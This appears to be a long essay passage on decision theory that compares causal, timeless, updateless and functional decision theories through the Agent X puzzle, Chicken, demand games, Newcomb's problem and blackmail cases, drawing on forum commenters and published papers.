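I think Dai is right, and this affects what the agent should do. Suppose the agent can either give way to demands for $9 or write 5 whatever it predicts. If it gives way, everyone demands $9 and it always gets $1. Let f be the fraction of opponents who are rocks and write 9 regardless, and suppose the rest learn the agent's policy and write 5 if it holds out. Holding out then averages 5(1 − f) dollars, which is more than $1 if f is below 0.8. So the agent should give way only if more than 80% of its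 opponents are rocks.

The difficulty is getting an agent to follow the second policy for the right reasons. One reader suggested that a strong agent could decide not to simulate its opponent. Slepnev replied, about a related problem, that the existing formal versions of UDT had no concept of "stop thinking". Such an agent calculates the human's number if it can, then treats the number as given. Dai proposes making the agent "logically updateless". UDT already ignores observations when it chooses a policy, and a logically updateless agent would also ignore the results of certain calculations. He adds that nobody yet knows how to do this without causing other problems.

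### A smaller version with two moves

In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015), a LessWrong user called Gram_Stone cut the demand game down to a total of $3. If you ignore the demands for 0 and 3, two moves are left. You can "cooperate" by asking for 1 or "defect" by asking for 2:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 1 | 1 |
| **You defect** | 2 | 0 |

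Gram_Stone also considers replacing the human with DefectBot, which always defects. Cooperating then gets you 1 and defecting gets you 0, so it seems rational to cooperate even though you know your opponent will defect.

Now suppose that you move without knowing the other player's move, and that the other player predicts yours and makes the best reply to the prediction. If it expects you to defect, it cooperates, and if it expects you to cooperate, it defects. Let p be the probability that it predicts correctly when you defect. Your expected payoffs are

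defecting: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

cooperating: 1.

Defecting is therefore the better choice if p is more than one half. You can take advantage of a predictor that is only slightly better than a coin toss, as long as it acts on its prediction.

The threshold is higher when a mistake does more harm. In the version of Chicken in the first table, let p be the chance of a correct prediction whichever move you make. If you go straight, you average p − 10(1 − p), or 11p − 10. If you swerve, you average −p, because a correct prediction leads the other driver to go straight. Going straight is better only if p is more than 5/6, or about 83%.

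In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, you can't make a predictor cooperate by being predictably stubborn. If it makes the best reply to its prediction, it will defect whatever it predicts, however accurate it is.

#### Is it really Chicken?

The commenter roystgnr objected to Gram_Stone's title because defecting no longer dominates. If you know that the other player will defect, your best move is to cooperate. Chicken is the standard two-player game with this feature.

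Another commenter, gjm, largely agreed but pointed out that the game didn't match Chicken exactly. In Gram_Stone's game, a cooperator gets 1 whatever the other player does, and so has no reason to care what that player chooses. But in Chicken, a driver who swerves would prefer the other driver to swerve too, because he then loses less face. Someone else thought the game was closer to the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

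These distinctions are reasonable, but only one of them bears on known defectors. Whether you should cooperate with a DefectBot depends on the order of the payoffs in the right-hand column of the table. That order is the same in Gram_Stone's game and Chicken, and reversed in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Why the better predictor does worse

People in Gram_Stone's thread disagreed about what the human was exploiting. One explanation is commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling had pointed out that visibly removing one of your own options can change which move makes sense for the other player. Once the predictor sees that the human won't cooperate, it has no reason to defect. According to gjm, God would lose at Chicken because he would see that you were not going to swerve and would have to swerve himself.

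The objection to this was that the human hadn't committed to anything. Writing a number is a move in the game, and until the human writes it, they are free to choose another. The reply was that the human's choice has the same effect as a commitment, since it narrows down what the predictor thinks the human might do. Another commenter compared it to a player who shows his move and leaves the room before the other has chosen. This seems right to me. An ordinary opponent has to see you give up your freedom to choose, but a good predictor will treat your choice as fixed while you can still change it.

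A sceptic in the thread attributed the loss to the agent's own predictability. The human knows that the agent will write 1 in reply to a 9, so each player is in effect predicting the other. The sceptic suggested making the agent's choices partly random and checking whether writing 9 was still a good idea. Gram_Stone answered that the human couldn't predict opponents in general. The human knows only that this opponent predicts well and infers the rest, whereas the agent can work out every move the human would make. Gram_Stone's calculation also allows for a fair amount of unreliability, since defecting remains the better choice until the predictor's accuracy falls to 50%.

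These two explanations fit together because the human needs the agent to predict the demand and also needs to know that the agent will give in. An agent that predicted the 9 but wrote 5 out of principle would be just as good a predictor, and the human would get nothing.

Commenters in this thread also discussed the rock, which beats any intelligent driver at Chicken when it rests on the accelerator. One said that stupidity could be an advantage, and another answered that the rock wins because it has nothing to lose. The first replied that you could equally well describe the rock as wanting to survive but being unable to act on that wish, since it would behave the same way. If it seems odd to say that a rock wins, you can imagine a driver who is panicking or has slow reactions. Having nothing to lose can't be the whole explanation, because the human in the demand game wants the money and would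 lose it all if the agent failed to give way.

Players can also use predictability to cooperate rather than to get the better of each other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other, and they suggest that accurate prediction could make trust and cooperation easier. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, you may want another player to be able to check that you will cooperate if they do.

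### Moving logically second

In August 2009, some months before Agent X appeared, Yudkowsky and Wei Dai discussed the same kind of advantage in terms of the order of decisions. A decision comes logically first if the other player takes it as given and responds to it, whichever decision is made earlier in time. In the demand game, both players could write their numbers at the same moment, and the agent's number would still be a reply to the human's.

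Yudkowsky's example was a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window. If you are logically second in Chicken, you see that your opponent can no longer turn, so you swerve. You therefore let your opponent win this way every time.

One suggestion in the discussion was that the order of moves depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B logically moves first. B can treat A's decision as depending on B's own, while A has to take B's decision as a fact. This would make greater computing power a handicap, which Yudkowsky was reluctant to accept. He thought a rational agent should never regret having more computing power or knowledge, because it could always choose not to use the extra. Since both players would like to move first, he expected that neither would manage it and that no fixed order would settle such games.

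Moving second can also be an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, you win if you can simulate your opponent and reply. Buyers and sellers who are unsure of the market price may each want the other to name a figure first. Moving second hurts when your best reply to an aggressive move is to yield, as in Chicken and the demand game.

The danger is different in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dai imagined two similar agents, one with enough computing power to simulate the other completely. Once the stronger agent knows the other's move, it is no longer uncertain about anything its own decision could be correlated with, so it defects. The weaker agent expects this and defects too. The stronger agent's knowledge leaves both worse off, with 1 each instead of the 2 that exact copies would have got, and the weaker agent gains no advantage from moving first.

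### Omega's three-player game

Dai also proposed a game with Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs in which a CDT agent does better than a TDT agent. Omega has built two TDT agents that can't modify themselves, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. You design a third player, and Omega's agents get to read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three players at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, without telling them whom they are facing. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0.

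Suppose you submit a CDT agent. When one of Omega's TDT agents plays, its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT agent, which will make the same move, or yours, which will defect. Cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting is worth 1. Omega's agents therefore cooperate, and your CDT agent gets 6 whenever Omega picks it. If you had submitted a TDT agent, everyone would have cooperated and it would have got 5.

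The example relies on a generous reward for cooperation. Let p be the chance that the opponent is another TDT agent. With Dai's payoffs, TDT agents cooperate if p is more than 20%. With the standard payoffs, they cooperate if p is more than 50%, the same threshold that applied to an unknown Agent X. In a game with two TDT agents and one CDT agent, p is one half, so the TDT agents would be indifferent under the standard payoffs.

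In a later version, which Dai gives in a reply under cousin_it's post, a mutation turns one member of a population of TDT agents into a CDT agent. Everyone knows that this has happened, but not to whom. If they pair off at random, the mutant defects against cooperators and does better than the rest. It would also want to avoid turning back into a TDT agent. Dai says this doesn't necessarily make TDT wrong, but he asks how we can be sure that we are not in the mutant's position. He still counts the problem as unsolved in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. A commenter there thought it less serious, because it is always useful if other people believe their choices are tied to yours when you know they aren't, just as it is useful to know you can get away with cheating when everyone else thinks they can't.

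#### Yudkowsky's defence

Yudkowsky had claimed that a TDT agent would have no reason to replace its own decision theory, but only in problems where your payoff depends on your decision and not on the algorithm that produces it. He said that if he wanted to defend this claim, he would say that Dai's game is not such a problem. Omega's agents respond to how your player's decision depends on theirs, so the payoff for defecting depends on the player's algorithm. A CDT player that defects gets 6, because Omega's agents cooperate anyway, while a TDT player that defected would get 1, because they would be defecting for the same reasons.

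This defence preserves the claim as Yudkowsky stated it, but it doesn't settle which player to submit. Even so, he called the game an interesting dilemma and thought it exposed a gap in his theory, which had no account of logical order.

He also compared the CDT player to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. TDT agents may go on cooperating if they are unlikely enough to meet the cardboard. It then gets a higher payoff than they do, but this doesn't make it more rational. A piece of cardboard whose "D" nobody chose does move logically first, but it can't adapt to anything more complicated. If you chose the cardboard because you expected the TDT agents to cooperate, your choice was itself a response to them, so it is much less clear that you moved first.

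Omega's agents might take advantage of this. Yudkowsky suggested that they could resolve to defect if you submitted a CDT player, to give you a reason to submit a TDT player instead:

| Your player | Omega's agents | Your player's payoff | Omega's agents' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | Either policy | 5 | 5 |
| CDT | Cooperate anyway | 6 | 2.5 |
| CDT | Defect in response | 1 | 1 |

If you are sure that the other side will respond to a CDT player by defecting, you submit a TDT player. But if you have irrevocably submitted a CDT player, the other side does better by cooperating anyway. Each side wants the other to believe that it won't give way, and both do badly if neither gives way. The players face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the choice of which player to submit has become something like Chicken.

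### What this means for Agent X

With Gram_Stone's payoffs, you could defend cooperation as the prudent way to deal with an opponent who is certain to defect, because you would get 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. You would cooperate under CDT as well as TDT, so a perfect predictor that knew this could never truthfully tell you that your move would match the paper's. You can't defend cooperation this way with Agent X's payoffs, which are those of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

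The Prisoner's Dilemma also lacks Chicken's contest over who moves first. In Chicken, if you always yield to a piece of paper with "Straight" written on it, other people have a reason to hand you one, and you may do better in the long run by refusing to yield. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if someone leaves a piece of paper marked "Defect" to play for them, they get 1 if you defect and 3 if you cooperate, so they can gain from your reply only if you are willing to cooperate with a known defector.

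## What winning is compared with

Most people who disagree about the piece of paper agree that you should do whatever wins. The commenter who warned about playing chicken with Omega pointed out that winning means doing better than the alternatives you could choose. People in the thread were comparing different things, and a move that wins in one comparison can lose in another.

### Four comparisons

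In the simplest comparison, the paper stays as it is and only your own move changes. Cooperating gets you 0 and defecting gets you 1. You compare the moves this way under CDT and under TDT with Yudkowsky's boundary rule. You don't need the announcement to make this comparison.

Alternatively, you can compare only the outcomes that the announcement allows. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma* does this for two players who each know that they can't cooperate while the other defects. They choose between (C, C) and (D, D), and (C, C) is clearly better. The post notes that people accept this more readily when they imagine playing an atom-by-atom replica of themselves. Sympathy for the replica may be part of the reason, but it is also easier to believe that you and a replica will decide alike. If you don't know what X is, Omega's announcement leaves you with the same two outcomes,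 worth 2 and 1, so you cooperate.

Once you have read the paper, (C, C) is impossible too, which leaves nothing to compare (D, D) with. You could still say that you should defect because no other outcome is possible, but that only predicts your move and gives no reason for it. The same argument would apply if defecting against the paper made you lose your house and cooperating made you rich.

You can also compare policies as they looked before Omega spoke, as in Model 1. With a perfect predictor, defecting is worth 1 and cooperating is worth v, the value of the alternative branch, so cooperating is better if v is more than 1.

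The commenter also wrote that by cooperating you choose nonexistence over (D, D), and that this is "not obviously a neutral choice". He is right, but the payoff table has no entry for nonexistence. Entering 0 would make defecting better, but the zero point of a payoff scale is arbitrary. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes the dilemma with prison sentences: five years each if both confess, one year each if both stay silent, and ten years for a prisoner who stays silent while the other confesses and goes free. If each year counts as −1, (D, D) is worth −5, so a nonexistence worth 0 makes cooperating better, even though the order of the payoffs is the same as before.

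| What you compare | Cooperating | Defecting | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your two moves, with the paper fixed | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Outcomes the announcement allows, X unknown | 2 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Outcomes the announcement allows, X known to defect | None | 1 | Nothing to compare |
| Policies, judged before the announcement | v | 1 | Depends on v |
| Nonexistence and (D, D) | No payoff given | 1 | None until you assign a payoff |

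Cooperating wins outright only when you don't know what X is, so that doesn't help with the paper. If "nonexistence" only means that you get whatever the alternative branch contains, its payoff is v, and you are comparing policies again. If it means that a version of you loses something by never becoming real, you first have to decide whether a version that never becomes real can lose anything.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

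The two serious candidates left are comparing moves with the paper fixed and comparing policies. Decision theorists have long had the same disagreement about Newcomb's problem. One-boxers ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", and point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million dollars.

Causal theorists answer, as Isaacs and Levinstein put it, that the one-boxer has grouped people wrongly. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among people who walk into a room containing only $1,000, and also among people who walk into a room containing $1,001,000. One-boxers tend to walk into better rooms, but causal theorists consider this irrelevant to what you should do once you are in one.

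Yudkowsky discusses a version of this exchange by the philosopher James Joyce. Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and Irene refuses it. Rachel explains that the psychologist making the predictions knew she was the type to take the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. Irene asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Rachel says she does, but that she is wishing for Irene's options, not endorsing her choice.

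Yudkowsky replies that to get those options, Rachel only has to be someone who would refuse the $1,000, for whatever reason. She doesn't need Irene's genes or way of thinking. She is unlike a smoker who wishes he didn't have the lesion, because giving up smoking wouldn't remove it.

The same argument, applied to Agent X, doesn't show that cooperators end up rich. Among people who have read the paper and heard the announcement, those who defect get 1 and any who cooperate get 0. So a cooperator has to say, like Irene, that she usually ends up in a better room. But the other room is no better if Omega's silence just leads to another game against the same paper.

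#### A case that counts against evidential theorists

Evidential theorists have used the argument about riches to defend their view, but Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case in which it counts against them. John's captors toss a fair coin to decide whether to torture him or let him go. Before telling him the result, they show him a light in each of two rounds. The light is red 90% of the time if they are going to torture him and 10% of the time if they are not. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red. They erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

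Suppose John never pays. A prisoner facing torture sees an average of 1.8 red lights, and a prisoner facing release sees 0.2, so 90% of red lights are followed by torture. If prisoners pay, the averages rise to 1.89 and 0.29, and only about 87% of red lights are followed by torture. So when John sees red, learning that he pays would be slightly better news than learning that he doesn't, and under EDT he pays.

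Paying doesn't change how the coin lands, and about 84% of the prisoners who ever see a red light face torture whether or not they pay. Those who pay have a dollar or two less and see more red lights, which makes each one less alarming. Under both CDT and FDT, John keeps his money.

An evidential theorist facing an unknown Agent X can be in a similar position. In Model 2, his willingness to cooperate after hearing the announcement lowered his average payoff and did not increase the number of CooperateBots among his opponents.

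### Could you have done better?

The two-boxer's case rests on a more general principle than the one about better rooms. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz calls it Could-Have-Done-Better. On this principle, you should not choose an act if you know of a particular alternative that would leave you better off. In Newcomb's problem, you know that one-boxing leaves you $1,000 worse off than two-boxing would. In the game with the paper, you know that cooperating gets you 0 when you could have had 1.

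Schwarz is responding to Arif Ahmed, who argues that anyone who accepts this principle for single choices should also accept it for sequences. Under the sequential version, you should not make a series of choices if you know in advance that some identifiable alternative series would leave you better off. Ahmed then gives an example, Newcomb Insurance, in which a causal theorist breaks the sequential principle.

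You face Newcomb's problem with an empty transparent box and an opaque box that holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take it alone. After choosing, but before you look inside, you must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. These are your total winnings:

| What you do | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
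|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet on "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet on "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet on "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

By the time you bet, you are almost certain the prediction was right, so you bet on "right". If you foresee this when choosing boxes, you can reasonably take either one or two under CDT, depending on what you think the predictor expected. But whichever you take, betting on "right" gets you $50 less in both columns than making the other choice and betting on "wrong". Ahmed concludes that causal theorists have no good reason left for the original principle.

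Schwarz answers that you control only the choice in front of you. When you are choosing boxes, your later bet is like another person's act, and when you are betting, you can't change the boxes. Two players who defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma also know that they would both have done better by cooperating, but neither can make that happen alone. Under his version of CDT, you take one box and bet on "right", which will probably get you $125. He agrees that this would be unacceptable if you controlled both choices at once, so your best move can depend on whether you make the choices together or one after the other.

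The $175 in the table deserves some suspicion, because you can get it only by taking two boxes when the predictor expected one, and this predictor hardly ever makes that mistake. People who take two boxes and bet on "wrong" nearly always lose $25. A one-boxer would say the same about the $1,001,000 in the original problem, since taking two boxes is better in each column but almost always puts you in the column where the predictor expected two.

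A causal theorist can sometimes lose money even when a predictor hasn't given her a worse set of options. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two scenarios in which an agent following CDT voluntarily gives up money. In the first, she makes a single choice and loses money on average. The second extends this to a diachronic Dutch book, a series of deals that she accepts one at a time but that together guarantee a loss. Rachel could say that $1,000 was the most she could have got, but that excuse is harder to make for a loss the agent accepted voluntarily.

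None of this gives you a reason to cooperate with the paper. It weakens one argument for holding the paper fixed, but you also defect under TDT, which doesn't use that argument.

### Which problems are a fair test?

If you compare decision theories by how rich their followers get, you can make any theory lose by inventing the right problem. For example, Omega could pay $1,000 to everyone who always takes the alphabetically first option and torture everyone else for a year. That would not make choosing alphabetically a good way to make decisions. Yudkowsky therefore limits the comparison to what he calls decision-determined problems.

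In a decision-determined problem, your payoff can depend on what you decide, or on what sort of decision you are going to make, but not on anything else about you, such as your name, your genes or the reasoning that led to the decision. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on your decision at two points, when the predictor fills the box and when you choose. But Nozick's original version is not decision-determined, because his predictor leaves box B empty if it expects you to choose by tossing a coin. A person who takes one box because of a coin toss then does worse than one who takes it after thinking.

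The restriction applies to how the problem works, not just to the results so far. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week. Vaccine B makes people with one gene ill for a month and people with another gene ill for a day. If everyone who has tried B happened to have the first gene, it would look from the records as if only the choice of vaccine mattered. But someone who knows she has the second gene should take B.

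Causal decision theorists do as well as anyone on a narrower class of problems, which Yudkowsky calls action-determined. In these, the payoff depends only on what you have done, so there are no predictors. He describes an agent called Gloria who does as well as anyone on the wider class. She works out what happens to people who make each decision, then chooses the decision with the best result. She need not believe that taking one box can fill it, though a causal agent watching her may think she does. She could be a short computer program that only looks up the result for each decision.

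A causal theorist can object that this class was chosen to suit Gloria, and that action-determined problems are the fair ones. Yudkowsky answers that other people do guess what you will do and treat you accordingly. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver might spend $20 on food and petrol to collect a $100 reward. He only wants to know whether he will get his money, and has no wish to punish rational people. Yudkowsky adds that if the driver's decision depends even slightly on signs of what a causal theorist will do, she will calculate her prospects slightly wrongly. He claims that a causal theorist who expects such problems, and who doesn't value her theory for its own sake, will wish she were Gloria, but he stops short of calling CDT irrational.

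Strictly, Agent X falls outside the class of decision-determined problems, for which Yudkowsky makes his case. His definition allows a problem to depend only on decisions that you definitely face at some point. If you would cooperate, a perfect Omega never makes the announcement, so you never face the decision it considered. Agent X still resembles a decision-determined problem, because Omega considers only how you would reply to the announcement. If it is treated as one, Gloria would compare v with 1.

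### A problem that rewards other people's theories

*Problematic Problems for TDT* tests whether a theory can do best on every fair problem. In one of its cases, Omega fills box B according to what a simulated TDT agent would do, whoever is playing. A TDT agent takes only box B, because the simulation makes the same decision she does, and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent also finds box B full, takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

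Some readers thought this unfair because only the TDT agent has to allow for being the simulation. In a variant where both kinds of agent are equally likely to be simulated, Omega tosses a fair coin, simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails, and puts the million in box B only if the simulated agent takes only box B.

Box B is empty on heads, because the CDT agent takes both boxes, and full on tails, because the TDT agent takes only box B. A TDT player therefore averages 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000, while a CDT player averages 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000. (The commenter who proposed the variant gave $500,500 for the CDT player, which leaves out the $1,000 that a two-boxer still gets when box B is empty.) The TDT agent would still gain nothing by acting like the CDT agent, because if both theories led to two-boxing, box B would always be empty and everyone would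 get $1,000.

You can see this by working out the averages for any two theories that Omega might simulate:

| | Other theory takes one box | Other theory takes both |
|---|---|---|
| **Your theory takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| **Your theory takes both** | $501,000 | $1,000 |

Your theory earns $499,000 more if it leads to one-boxing than if it leads to two-boxing, whatever the other theory does. The CDT agent gets $1,000 more than the TDT agent only because the TDT agent's one-boxing fills the box for both of them. The CDT player in Dai's three-player game benefited from other people's cooperation in the same way.

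So the most you can get may be less than the most anyone gets. A commenter noted that the original case seems to pass Yudkowsky's test of fairness, since Omega never asks what theory the player follows, yet it works like an unfair test. The problem is that Gloria needs to look up results in a table that is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on her. If Omega simulates her, she can't fill in the table until she knows her own decision.

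One proposed solution was for the TDT agent to look for a difference between her own code and the simulated code, even a comment that doesn't affect how the program runs. If she finds one, she knows she isn't the simulation and can take both boxes. A critic worried that agents who distinguished themselves from near-copies so easily would also stop cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The reply was that two near-copies playing each other both see the same small difference, so their positions still match, whereas the simulated agent in Newcomb's problem sees no difference. But Omega can always simulate the exact program that is playing, so the proposal doesn't produce a theory that does best on every problem.

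Another condition is that you know the whole problem. Otherwise, Omega could offer you $1,000,000 or a slap with a wet fish, having secretly arranged to give something far better to anyone who would choose the slap. You would regret taking the money, but you couldn't have foreseen that with any decision theory.

### What you can already see

Schwarz's criticism of FDT is about what counts as doing better. He considers a man who can pay a blackmailer $1, once, to keep secret an indiscretion that would ruin him. Schwarz thinks the man should obviously pay. Under FDT he may have to refuse, because the blackmailer would probably have left him alone if he were the sort of person who refuses. Schwarz finds this irrelevant, because the man is already facing blackmail and can't choose not to be.

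In the comments, he and a reader work out a more everyday example. Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying him, she worked out that FDT would have him return the $9, and that this amused her so much that she paid him $20. If FDT would not have had him return it, she would have paid him only $10. Fred has the $20 in his wallet and doesn't want to give any of it back.

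Under CDT, Fred keeps all $20. Under FDT, he returns $9 and is left with $11, because he would have got only $10 if FDT had him refuse. If you compare people who already have $20 in their wallets, those who keep it all are $9 better off. If you compare people by how they would answer Alice, and she predicts them correctly, those who would return the money end up with $11 and the others with $10. Nobody disputes these figures, but people disagree about which comparison should determine what Fred does on Friday.

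Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average over a whole population. But he prefers to compare the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agent came to face them, and he thinks selfish CDT agents generally win by that measure. He admits he can't prove his test is better.

Yudkowsky and Soares had tried to settle this with a standard of fairness, claiming that FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT whenever your beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on your actual and counterfactual behaviour in the dilemma. Including counterfactual behaviour brings back Agent X, which Yudkowsky's earlier definition left out. Schwarz replies that different theorists will read "depends" differently. An evidential theorist will take it to mean evidential dependence, and EDT will then often do better. A causal theorist will say that the outcome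 of Newcomb's problem also depends on what is in the box, which the player can't control. He concludes that FDT wins by this standard only on a reading tailored to FDT.

Yudkowsky had answered a similar objection in 2010. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper had described a version of Newcomb's problem in which you open box B before deciding whether to take the other $1,000. Of a million people tested, 10,000 find a million dollars, and only 100 of those take the extra $1,000. Gibbard and Harper thought it absurd for the other 9,900 to leave money they could see, and concluded that something must be wrong with the argument about riches. Yudkowsky replied that they were judging the choice by the theories they already held, and that you can never change your mind if you reject every new theory whose advice seems absurd under your current one.

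His example is Abby, who takes the alphabetically first option whenever she has exactly four options. Offered four bets, she takes an 8% chance of $100 over a 90% chance of $10,000 because "eight" comes first, and any other choice feels absurd to her. She can still notice that people who choose differently end up richer. Her case is a good reason not to trust a feeling of absurdity, but it doesn't settle Fred's. Abby's rule loses her money on any fair comparison, including with people offered the same four bets, but when Fred returns the $9, he does worse than other people with $20 in their wallets.

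#### How reliable is the predictor?

One of Schwarz's readers objected that the cases where FDT does worse are impossible, because with a perfect predictor, a person who would refuse to pay never receives the threat. Schwarz replied that he meant predictors who are very good but sometimes wrong. Another reader pointed out that under FDT you would then pay if the demand was small enough.

Suppose a blackmailer demands $1, exposure would cost you $100,000, and he misjudges you with probability e, whether you would pay or refuse. If you would refuse, he threatens you only by mistake, and you lose an average of e × $100,000. If you would pay, you lose an average of (1 − e) × $1. Refusing is better only if e is below about 1 in 100,000. If he demands $99,000 instead, refusing is better whenever e is below about 49.7%.

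The reader was right that the size of the demand matters, and Schwarz agreed. Schwarz was also right that under FDT, you refuse to pay even $1 if the blackmailer predicts reliably enough. But his example is less of a problem for FDT than it first seems, because most people's intuitions about blackmail come from people who can't predict that well.

Schwarz also suggests that changing what an agent cares about could provide the benefits of FDT. A proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in has little to fear from blackmailers who know this. A CDT agent who cares as much about her twin's payoff as her own will cooperate with the twin, because with the standard payoffs this raises their total from 3 to 4 if the twin cooperates, and from 2 to 3 if the twin defects. Agent X has no interests for her to care about, so she defects and gets 1 instead of 0. She would cooperate only if somebody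 else were collecting Agent X's winnings, because cooperating would then raise their total from 2 to 3.

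## Whether a counterfactual copy loses anything

With a perfect predictor, nobody hears the announcement and then cooperates with the paper. A counterfactual copy is a version of you who does so in a described situation that doesn't occur. Commenters in the thread took three positions on whether such a copy can lose anything.

### The three positions

The commenter who warned about playing chicken said that a situation is counterfactual if its description contradicts itself or doesn't follow from a past that you are treating as real. Any feature of a situation can make it counterfactual, including an agent's decision. If Omega has truthfully announced that your move matches X's, and X defects, your cooperating creates the contradiction. You are therefore giving up (D, D), which is worth 1, for nonexistence, and you need a reason to think this is a good trade.

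A critic replied that a counterfactual copy can't change the fact that it is counterfactual. It can affect how many real people have the same experiences, and its choice is sometimes linked to what a real person does. But Omega has predicted that the real you will defect, so nothing real changes if the copy cooperates. The copy loses nothing by differing from the real you unless it values being the same, which the critic thought would be silly.

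A third participant wanted to know where the counterfactual calculation takes place, because that determines what "nonexistence" means. Since the puzzle gives no wider context, they thought that you should clearly cooperate and that any agent that doesn't is broken. In their view, if you find yourself in this situation, you don't matter, and your job is to "not exist so the actual you can win".

The critic's argument assumes that the copy cooperates while the real you defects, but a true copy would apply the same reasoning to the same information and make the same move as you. The third argument works only if there is an actual you who gains something when the copy cooperates. Whether there is one depends on the alternative branch, where Omega makes no announcement.

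### Where the copy runs

Suppose Omega predicts your move by simulating you. Omega shows the simulation the paper, makes the announcement to it and watches what it does. If the simulation cooperates, Omega says nothing to the real you, who gets v, the value of the alternative branch. If the simulation defects, Omega makes the announcement to the real you, who also defects and gets 1. A simulation that cares about the real you should therefore cooperate if v is more than 1, as the third commenter would advise, even though it can't make itself real by doing so.

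Even a causal decision theorist might cooperate if she doesn't know whether she is the simulation or the real player. Suppose she thinks both are equally likely, cares only about the real player's payoff, and expects the other version of herself to defect. Defecting is worth 1 in either case. Cooperating is worth v if she is the simulation and 0 if she is real, for an average of v/2, so she cooperates if v is more than 2. Her threshold is higher than UDT's because she treats the other version's move as fixed.

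This works only if she knows what counts as a copy of her. One commenter on a similar argument about Newcomb's problem pointed out that nobody knows how to build an agent that can find its own copies. It isn't clear whether a rough simulation counts, or an encrypted one, or a prediction made without any simulation.

Omega may not need a simulation to predict you. Someone in the same discussion gave the example of a short program that does nearly a million steps of pointless arithmetic and then returns 42. You can predict its output by reading the last line. Others replied that reading the last line still models the part of the program that matters, but that part may be very small. If Omega predicts you this way, nobody hears the announcement and cooperates, even in a simulation, so nobody loses anything.

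The puzzle is only a description and doesn't specify how Omega makes its prediction. If no one runs the copy, it is hard to see who would suffer the nonexistence in the first commenter's trade. Your disposition to cooperate still matters, because a real Omega could respond to it.

### How much of you does the predictor copy?

In notes on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about whether you can control the past, Nate Soares considers exact copies of you in two identical rooms. He thinks that "you" refers to both, and that there is no further fact about which one is really you. But a predictor seldom needs a copy of your whole mind. Soares imagines Omega's little sister, Omicron, who can't predict what you would draw but can easily predict whether you will one-box. She only has to reason correctly about your decision algorithm, the much smaller part of you that settles simple choices.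 Soares therefore prefers to say that the algorithm, rather than he as a whole person, controls what is in the box.

He illustrates this with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who doubts the other is safer hunting a hare. If he and Carlsmith do the same short calculation and both choose the stag, the calculation governs both of their actions, but neither man controls the other. If they each had to draw a picture to amuse a child, with a bonus for drawing the same one, their pictures would probably not match. Carlsmith replied that he identifies with his whole self, so it would still feel as though he were controlling something far away, and he suspected that they might end up arguing about the best way to talk.

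Omega probably needs only the algorithm to predict your reply about the paper. A calculation that compares a few payoffs has no memories and expects no winnings, so it seems odd to say that the calculation loses something by never becoming real. A whole person could lose something, but the algorithm's output has already determined which branch she is in.

Soares also has a simpler, similar puzzle. You may have either a cookie or a bonk on the head, and you are going to choose the bonk. Taking the cookie would make the second statement false, so you can't assume that you would end up with a cookie. You need to be told what would happen instead. If you would get two cookies, you should take the cookie, but if you would die alone in a desert, you should take the bonk. For Agent X, the missing information is v.

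### What Omega tells the simulation

Stuart Armstrong pointed out that a supposedly truthful Omega lies to its simulations. In Newcomb's problem, Omega tells the simulated player that it has already made its decision, which isn't yet true. In counterfactual mugging, when the coin lands in your favour, Omega tells the simulated you that it landed against you. The arguments for one-boxing and for paying work only if the simulation believes these statements. If Omega predicts your choice without a simulation, it tells no lies, but it still estimates what you would do if you believed a false statement from Omega.

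With Agent X, too, Omega tells the simulation that its move will match the paper's. If the simulation cooperates, that statement is false, and Omega doesn't make the announcement to the real you, so it has never lied to a real person.

Cooperating seemed contradictory because you knew the announcement was true, but you don't know that if you might be the simulation. One reader of Armstrong's post suggested that Omega could be honest with everyone by saying, "Either I am simulating you to gauge your response, or this is reality". It could add that, if this is reality, it has already predicted your response. In our puzzle, Omega could say that either it is simulating you or your move will match X's. You could then read the paper, believe Omega and cooperate without contradiction, though you would have to conclude that you were the simulation.

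Another reader objected that this changes the problem. You would now think you had at least a 50% chance of being switched off after you answered, so you might care more about staying alive than about the money. This is the most literal version of the first commenter's trade, since the copy does stop existing. But if Omega ends the simulation after either answer, the prospect of being switched off gives the copy no reason to prefer defecting.

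### A message that you could disprove

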